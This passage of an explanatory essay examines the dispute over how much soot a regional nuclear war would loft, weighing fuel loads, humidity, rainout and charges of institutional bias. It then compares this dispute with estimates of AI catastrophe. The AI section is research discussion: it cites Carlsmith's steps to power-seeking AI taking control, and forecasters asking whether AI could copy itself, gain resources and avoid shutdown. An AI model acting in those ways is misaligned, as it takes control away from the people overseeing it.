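Wagman and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, another US nuclear weapons laboratory, tested how the amount of fuel affects the climate in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020). Like the Los Alamos group, they simulated individual plumes and then put the soot into a global climate model, but included moisture. When each fire burned 1 g/cm² of fuel, the soot soon fell out of the troposphere and had no effect on the global climate. When a hundred fires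 each burned 16 g/cm², soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface.

The same two models can therefore produce either group's conclusion, depending on the fuel. But the amount of fuel burned was an input, so the simulations can't show which amount is realistic. If each fire covered 13 km² and produced 20 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel, the heavier case would yield about 4 Tg, close to the total in the severe estimate. The 6 g/cm² in the Kanpur example lies between the two cases, where the outcome is harder to predict.

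In the Livermore simulations, the soot also blocked sunlight for less time, about 4 years compared with 8 to 15 in earlier studies, and the result was sensitive to the composition of the smoke. Duration also depends on location, since particles leave the stratosphere sooner near the poles than in the tropics. The University of Exeter's *Nuclear war at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* reported effects lasting about 6 years, with the Northern Hemisphere cooling by about 1°C in the first year.

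The Los Alamos group had left out moisture. In *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* (2020), Redfern, Lundquist and colleagues, including Toon, simulated fires with the same fuel in air of different humidity to isolate the effect of moisture. The simulated fires covered circles with a radius of 2 or 4 km and burned for 90 minutes. The team recorded how much smoke rose above 9 km and above 12 km, the bottom of the stratosphere in their model.

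| Relative humidity | 2 km fire: above 9 km | 2 km fire: above 12 km | 4 km fire: above 9 km | 4 km fire: above 12 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.3% | 0.2% | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| 25% | 7.2% | 0.1% | 5.9% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 14.8% | 1.8% |
| 75% | 30.8% | 6.9% | 19.8% | 2.6% |

Increasing the humidity from dry air to 75% raised the amount of smoke above 12 km about thirtyfold for the smaller fire and threefold for the larger one. Stronger wind greatly reduced the amount of smoke that reached high altitudes. For the smaller fire in dry air, 15% of the smoke was above 9 km with a wind of 0.5 metres per second, but almost none was with a wind of 7.5 metres per second.

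Redfern and colleagues also checked whether their fires would run out of oxygen, the Los Alamos group's explanation for why extra fuel added so little soot. They concluded that inflowing air would supply enough. But their fuel was logging debris at 1.3 g/cm², most of which burned within minutes, and no firestorm formed. The result therefore doesn't rule out an oxygen shortage at the 72 g/cm² that the Los Alamos group tested.

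Moisture matters because a dry plume loses buoyancy as it rises. Rising dry air expands and cools by about 10°C per kilometre, while the surrounding tropical air gets only about 6°C colder, so the plume loses about 4°C of its extra warmth per kilometre. To stay buoyant from 1 km up to a stratosphere that begins at 15 km, it must start nearly 60°C warmer than its surroundings, and warmer still if it mixes with the air around it. In simulations, firestorm plumes are only about 20 to 30°C warmer at 1 km, and making the fire wider doesn't help. The rest of the warmth comes from latent heat, which is released when water vapour in the plume condenses.

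Humidity lifts smoke higher even in the atmosphere that the Los Alamos group used. With a fire of similar size and heat, smoke settles at about 5 km in dry air but reaches 12 km when the relative humidity is 70%. The plume behaves much as it would in dry air only when the humidity is 20% or less. The Robock–Toon group was therefore right that a dry simulation can't represent a firestorm in humid air. But the air over South Asia is much drier in some months than in others, so the season of the war could greatly affect how high the smoke rises.

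### What rain removes

The clouds that help lift smoke in moist air can also produce rain that brings it down. In the simulations by Redfern and colleagues, the smaller fire sent less smoke above 9 km at 25% humidity than in dry air, because falling rain and ice carried some of it back down. The simulations did not include soot sticking to droplets, which would remove more smoke.

The age of soot also affects how much of it rain removes. Fresh soot repels water, so cloud droplets don't readily form on it. As it ages, it gains a coating of organic compounds and sulphates that attracts water, which takes about a day in wildfire smoke. A strong plume rises within minutes to hours, so its soot may pass through the cloud before it becomes easy to wash out. Soot that stays in the troposphere for longer is easier for rain to remove. The National Academies committee found no measurements of how rain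 removes soot from nuclear fires, and called the process a major unknown.

The Australian wildfires of 2019 and 2020 provide a rough check on the whole sequence from fire to stratosphere. Combining satellite estimates, the committee calculated that the fires emitted 7.5 Tg of smoke particles, of which about 1.1 Tg reached the stratosphere. Allowing for the large errors in both figures, it put the average share reaching the stratosphere at 28%, plus or minus 27 percentage points.

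The two groups' results imply quite different shares of soot remaining. Mills and colleagues had 3.6 Tg left after the early rain, or 58% of the emissions before Toon and colleagues' 20% deduction. In the Los Alamos group's no-rubble case, 0.8 Tg of 3.7 Tg remained, or 22%. The Australian average is closer to the Los Alamos figure, but its range extends almost to 58%. The average is also lowered by many fires too weak to form storm clouds. The committee expects some fires in a nuclear war to be similarly weak, where fuel is sparse or buildings have collapsed.

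Wildfires also offer evidence on self-lofting. Yu and colleagues (2019) attributed the rise of the 2017 British Columbia smoke to its black carbon. The Australian smoke rose from 14 to 30 km between January and March 2020, although only about 2% of it was black carbon. Some simulations of nuclear war have assumed pure black carbon, which would rise faster and stay up longer than real smoke. Smoke from cities would probably fall between pure black carbon and wildfire smoke, since burning buildings give off about four times as much black carbon as organic carbon.

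The Los Alamos group has since added clouds to its modeling. In *Informed Multi-scale Approach Applied to the British Columbia Fires* (2023), Reisner and colleagues used their fire model to drive a second model that simulates individual clouds, and applied both to the fires of 12 and 13 August 2017. They accept that storm clouds above fires can put enough smoke into the lower stratosphere to cool the climate for months or years. Adding the cloud model fills the main gap in the 2018 study, though for a forest fire instead of a burning city.

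The group turned to cities in a 2025 book chapter, *Firestorms, Fallout, and Atmospheric Turbulence Induced by a Nuclear Detonation*, which simulated idealised explosions over Dallas and Hiroshima. The bombs exploded high enough that little radioactive debris should have fallen nearby, but the fires interacted with the clouds and brought significant fallout to the ground. This supports the group's 2019 argument that clouds above a burning city can wash particles out of the air. It doesn't establish how much soot the clouds would remove, because bomb debris includes much larger particles than soot.

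### The National Academies' verdict

The US Congress requested the National Academies review in its defence legislation for 2021. The committee ran no models and did not estimate the outcome of any particular war, so it did not choose between the two groups. It considered climate simulations relatively reliable and found greater uncertainty about fires and their emissions.

The committee concluded that many weapons exploding in areas with a lot of fuel could spread smoke around the world for years, while fewer weapons or less fuel might affect only one region. It did not say how many weapons or how much fuel would be needed for smoke to spread worldwide. The National Academies report adds that reasonable assumptions about how smoke behaves can lead to "vastly different outcomes for the same scenario".

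The committee also questioned which wars researchers choose to model. It thought a country more likely to use about half of its arsenal than all of it, and expected military planners to favour targets outside cities. Either choice would reduce the soot from a war, whichever group is right about the fires. In the 100-bomb scenario, by contrast, every bomb falls on a crowded district.

The committee's main recommendation was a series of model intercomparison projects, in which several teams run their models with the same inputs and compare the results. Fire modellers would estimate the highest and lowest plausible amounts of soot, and climate modellers would then test that range. The Los Alamos group had informally made such a comparison when it ran its climate model with the other group's soot, but the larger disagreement is about the fires. A United Nations panel on the effects of nuclear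 war is due to report in 2027.

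## The charge of bias, and the comparison with AI risk estimates

Most scientists who expect severe cooling work at universities or civilian research centres, while the best-known sceptics work at laboratories that design nuclear weapons. Andrew Ross, a doctoral candidate in history at Georgetown University, argues in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025) that institutional interests have shaped how each side judges the technical uncertainties.

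### Results and employers

The argument starts from nuclear strategy. A country that plans for a possible first strike has to assume it could survive its own attack. If smoke from the enemy's burning cities ruined harvests everywhere, even an attack that met no retaliation could destroy the attacker. Robock and Toon called this "self-assured destruction" in the title of a 2012 article. Los Alamos and Livermore belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons. In Ross's view, the laboratories benefit materially from an aggressive nuclear posture, and therefore from mild estimates of cooling.

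Ross illustrates the split with a 1980s feud between Carl Sagan and Edward Teller, a nuclear physicist at Livermore. Sagan argued that nuclear winter made a first strike irrational. Teller called Sagan a "propagandizer" but did not directly deny that a war might cool the climate. He argued that too much was uncertain for anyone to know. The National Academies committee reached a similar view of the uncertainties four decades later, so Teller's stake in the answer did not make his argument wrong.

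The opposite charge is that nuclear winter research serves disarmament. Leading Livermore scientists made it in the 1980s. The charge has some basis. Supporters of the 2017 UN treaty banning nuclear weapons cite the climate effects of war as a reason to join, and in 2022 Robock said the group's famine research showed that the nine nuclear-armed states should sign. Ross accepts that neither side was politically neutral, and that criticism of the severe estimates is not always dubious.

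Ross also cites the conduct of weapons laboratory scientists, saying that they don't collaborate with their civilian counterparts, who learn of the laboratories' work from conferences and publications. At a National Academies meeting in 2023, the Los Alamos climate scientist Manvendra Dubey moved from a technical question to national security, and said scientists needed to be "very even handed". Ross takes this to mean that Dubey prefers moderate estimates whatever the evidence shows, but a few spoken remarks are weak evidence for that. The claim about collaboration also fits poorly with Reisner's 2019 seminar at the National Center for Atmospheric Research, which ended with a request for other scientists' help.

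If employers determined results, Livermore's findings should match those of Los Alamos. Ross treats the two laboratories as one camp, but cites only the 2018 Los Alamos paper as evidence that they have returned to the subject. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, the Livermore team found marked cooling when the fires burned dense fuel. This counts against a simple link between employer and result, but it doesn't independently support every part of the severe estimate, because the team set the soot at 5 Tg per hundred fires to match earlier studies. It therefore tested how high the smoke would rise, but not how much there would be.

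The Los Alamos group also published a run in which its climate model reproduced the severe result when using the other group's soot assumptions. Anyone trying to discredit the severe estimate would have had good reason to leave that run out.

The direction in which each group's choices push its answer is a better test of bias than the group's affiliation. The Los Alamos group's emission factor greatly increased the soot, while its sparse fuel, dry air and short fire probably reduced the amount that reached the stratosphere. The Robock–Toon group assumed that everything burns and applied a high fuel figure to the most crowded districts, both of which increase the soot. But it also used 5 Tg of soot instead of its own total of 6.6 Tg, and assumed that no smoke goes straight into the stratosphere. Neither group seems to have consistently made choices that favor one answer.

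The later revisions are less reassuring, because both widened the gap. The Robock–Toon group raised its total for the same war to 8.7 Tg, while the Los Alamos group said its emission factor was 10 to 100 times too high. Each group may have had good grounds, but people tend to look hardest for errors whose correction would strengthen their case. This bias requires no dishonesty, and it could affect scientists at a university as easily as those at a weapons laboratory.

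### Two worst cases

Each group called its own simulation a worst case, but they meant different kinds of fire. When the result is mild, the label implies that any real war would do less harm, which is true only if every important input is at its highest plausible value. The Los Alamos group set the emission factor far above that level and the fuel load far below the other group's figures, so its first result was not an upper bound.

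Readers may mistake the Robock–Toon group's upper estimate for a prediction. It assumes that a hundred bombs all reach crowded districts and all start firestorms that burn everything, which would be close to the worst that such a war could do. Later studies start from the resulting soot and often don't mention that the amount is an upper estimate.

### How 5 and 150 teragrams travel

*Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which Robock co-authored, estimated deaths from skin cancer after a nuclear war. It took ultraviolet levels from earlier work instead of running new climate simulations. For a war between India and Pakistan, it used two studies, by Bardeen and colleagues (2021) and Yook and colleagues (2025), that both started from 5 Tg of soot. For a war between the United States and Russia, it used a run by Bardeen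 and colleagues with 150 Tg.

| War and source of ultraviolet levels | Change in skin cancer deaths by the end of the simulation | Change over a century |
|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg, Bardeen and colleagues | 5,300 more (15 years) | 21,200 more |
| 5 Tg, Yook and colleagues | 9,800 more (10 years) | about 75,000 more |
| 150 Tg, Bardeen and colleagues | 8,500 fewer (15 years) | 15,800 fewer |

The larger war leads to fewer skin cancer deaths because its soot at first blocks about 90% of the most harmful ultraviolet light. It takes several years for enough soot to clear that the damaged ozone layer lets in more of this light than usual. The amount of soot can therefore change even the direction of the effect.

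Xu and colleagues do not discuss whether 5 or 150 Tg of soot is realistic. Their limitations section covers sunburn thresholds, skin colour, behaviour, post-war health and differences between the two atmospheric simulations. These uncertainties are real, and the differences between the simulations alone change the century total for the smaller war by a factor of 3.5. But the paper gives no range for the soot, the most disputed number in the chain of estimates, and does not cite the Los Alamos papers.

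The famine estimates by Xia and colleagues also depend on an assumed amount of soot. Their crop and fishery models can show how that amount would affect food supplies, but they can't show that a particular war would produce it. Studies of climate, ozone, crops and cancer all take the 5 Tg figure from the same source, though a reader who sees it in all four may think that four lines of research support it.

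Even the original figure relies partly on earlier estimates. Hess traces its 20% deduction for rain to a 1990 paper by Turco, Toon and others, who gave a range of 10 to 25% and said they had originally estimated 25 to 50%. With a 50% deduction, the 2007 totals would be more than a third lower before any climate model ran.

### Combining the two estimates

Comparing nuclear winter with other dangers often requires a single number, and analysts outside the field have tried to get one by weighting both groups' estimates. For a large war involving the United States and Russia, such calculations put expected famine deaths in the tens of millions if all the weight goes to the Los Alamos group, in the billions if it all goes to the Robock–Toon group, and in the hundreds of millions if the weights are equal.

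The result also depends on the kind of average. In the 100-bomb scenario, Mills and colleagues had 3.6 Tg of soot left after the early rain, while the Los Alamos group had 0.8 Tg. Reducing the Los Alamos figure tenfold, the smallest correction the group suggested for its emission factor, leaves 0.08 Tg. The two can then be combined in several ways:

- The ordinary average is (3.6 + 0.08) ÷ 2 = 1.84 Tg.
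- The geometric mean, which suits quantities that differ by large factors, is √(3.6 × 0.08) = 0.54 Tg.
- If the two figures mark the 5th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the mean is about 1.05 Tg.
- If they mark the 25th and 75th percentiles, the mean is about 29 Tg.

The last figure is eight times the severe estimate, and no one has proposed anything close to it for this war. It comes from the distribution's long upper tail, which the analyst added by deciding how much probability lies outside the two estimates. If cooling is proportional to soot, the first two methods give about 0.82°C and 0.24°C, so even a routine choice of average changes the answer by a factor of 3.4.

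A deeper objection to averaging is that the groups disagree about whether a firestorm would form. If a firestorm lifts most of the soot and an ordinary fire lifts almost none, the average describes an outcome that neither group expects. Averaging still makes sense if half the targets would burn like Hiroshima and half wouldn't, because the war would then produce an intermediate amount of soot. But if one group has the physics wrong, the error applies to all hundred fires. A government would then face an even chance of severe cooling or almost none, and would need to prepare differently than if moderate cooling were certain.

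The objection overstates the role of the firestorm. In the Los Alamos simulations, the densest fuel produced what the group considered a firestorm, yet the share of soot above 12 km hardly changed. Analysts would do better to put separate ranges on fuel, combustion, emission factor and plume height, including the effect of moisture. They could then see which uncertainty affects the result most, and replace guesses with measurements as they become available.

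### Multiplying the steps to an AI catastrophe

Published estimates of catastrophic risk from AI raise some of the same problems. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the risk into six steps and estimated the probability of each happening by 2070, given that the earlier ones do.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building AI systems that can plan, act and understand their situation becomes feasible | 65% |
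| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause very great damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost control | 40% |
| The loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith's probabilities multiply to about 5%, and he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The soot calculation is similar in structure, multiplying five uncertain terms. In both calculations, small errors in the same direction compound. If five of the terms are each a fifth below their true values, the true answer is about three times the estimate.

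However, the difficulty of building safe AI can't be measured the way engineers can measure the furniture in a building in Kanpur, by weighing it. Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith wrote the report, asked outside reviewers to assess it. Their estimates of the overall probability, based on the same argument, ranged from far below 1% to more than 75%.

The estimates also measure different things. The two nuclear groups assume that the war has happened and estimate its effect on the climate. Carlsmith's figure includes the chance that people build and deploy the dangerous systems. A comparable nuclear estimate would have to include the probability of the war, which cannot be calculated from atmospheric physics.

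### Specialists and superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Specialists in various dangers shared arguments with superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting short-term questions, and participants tried to persuade one another. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023) reported the median forecasts in *Forecasting Existential Risks*, defining a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

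| Event by 2100 | Specialists in that danger | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| Nuclear weapons cause human extinction | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Nuclear weapons cause a catastrophe | 8% | 4% |

Specialists gave extinction from AI about eight times the probability that superforecasters did, and the ratio for nuclear extinction was almost as large, so the gap is not specific to AI. Specialists may know more, but people who already think a danger is serious are also more likely to make a career of studying it. Both groups in the nuclear winter dispute are specialists, so deferring to experts would not settle it.

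A second project tried to find the source of the disagreement about AI. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. Neither group changed its estimate much after extended discussion. The participants then looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers might change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to one of these top questions to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

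When the Los Alamos group put the other side's soot estimate into its own climate model, the disagreement about climate almost disappeared, leaving a dispute about fires. People who disagree about AI risk, by contrast, have no shared model into which they can put each other's assumptions. They also have no equivalent of Hiroshima or Hamburg, where fires of the relevant kind left evidence of their area and duration.

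AI forecasters do have an advantage, because many of their shorter-term predictions soon prove right or wrong. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's early forecasts. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists had given them 24.6%. One of these results was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and specialists 8.6%.

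Both groups had underestimated the speed of AI progress. Fast progress bears most directly on the early steps in Carlsmith's argument. If the first two were certain and the other four stayed the same, his overall estimate would rise from 5% to about 10%. But faster progress is much weaker evidence about whether the systems will seek power or whether people could stop them. Across all the tournament's resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy was unrelated to beliefs about long-term risk. The check therefore gives no reason to favor either the people with high estimates or those with low ones.

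### Interests and policy

It is harder to infer people's interests from their employer in AI than in nuclear weapons research. An AI company may gain prestige and investment from claims that its technology is powerful enough to be dangerous, but the same claims invite regulation. Safety researchers depend on funders who take the danger seriously, and Open Philanthropy has supported both the Forecasting Research Institute and Carlsmith's work. The two fields share a funder in the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI and paid for the ultraviolet study by Xu and colleagues. As with the weapons laboratories, a funder's interest is a reason to examine the assumptions closely, but it can't show which are wrong.

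The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to using these numbers at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to estimate a probability: counting similar past events, calculating from a well-understood theory, and using personal judgement. Human extinction by AI has no similar past events and no such theory, so forecasters have only personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on ordinary questions can't show that someone is skilled at judging very rare events. If a forecaster says 1% when the true probability is 0.01%, the outcome will almost never reveal the error.

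The tournament's results give this argument some support, since short-term accuracy did not predict views on long-term risk. The nuclear dispute suggests that theory is less of a safeguard than it might seem. Both groups worked from established physics, but their estimates of the soot that would remain in the air still differed severalfold because the physics needed inputs that no one had measured.

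One reply is that governments can't avoid judging the risk, because even a decision to do nothing about AI rests on a belief about how likely disaster is. An explicit number at least lets others see and challenge that belief. This is a good argument for publishing the steps and the range, as Carlsmith did, but a weaker one for passing on the final percentage without them, as happened with the 5 Tg soot figure.

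Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer governments to choose measures that are worthwhile across a wide range of estimates. Some precautions against nuclear winter meet that standard. Food reserves, for example, would also help after a large volcanic eruption, whichever group is right about burning cities.
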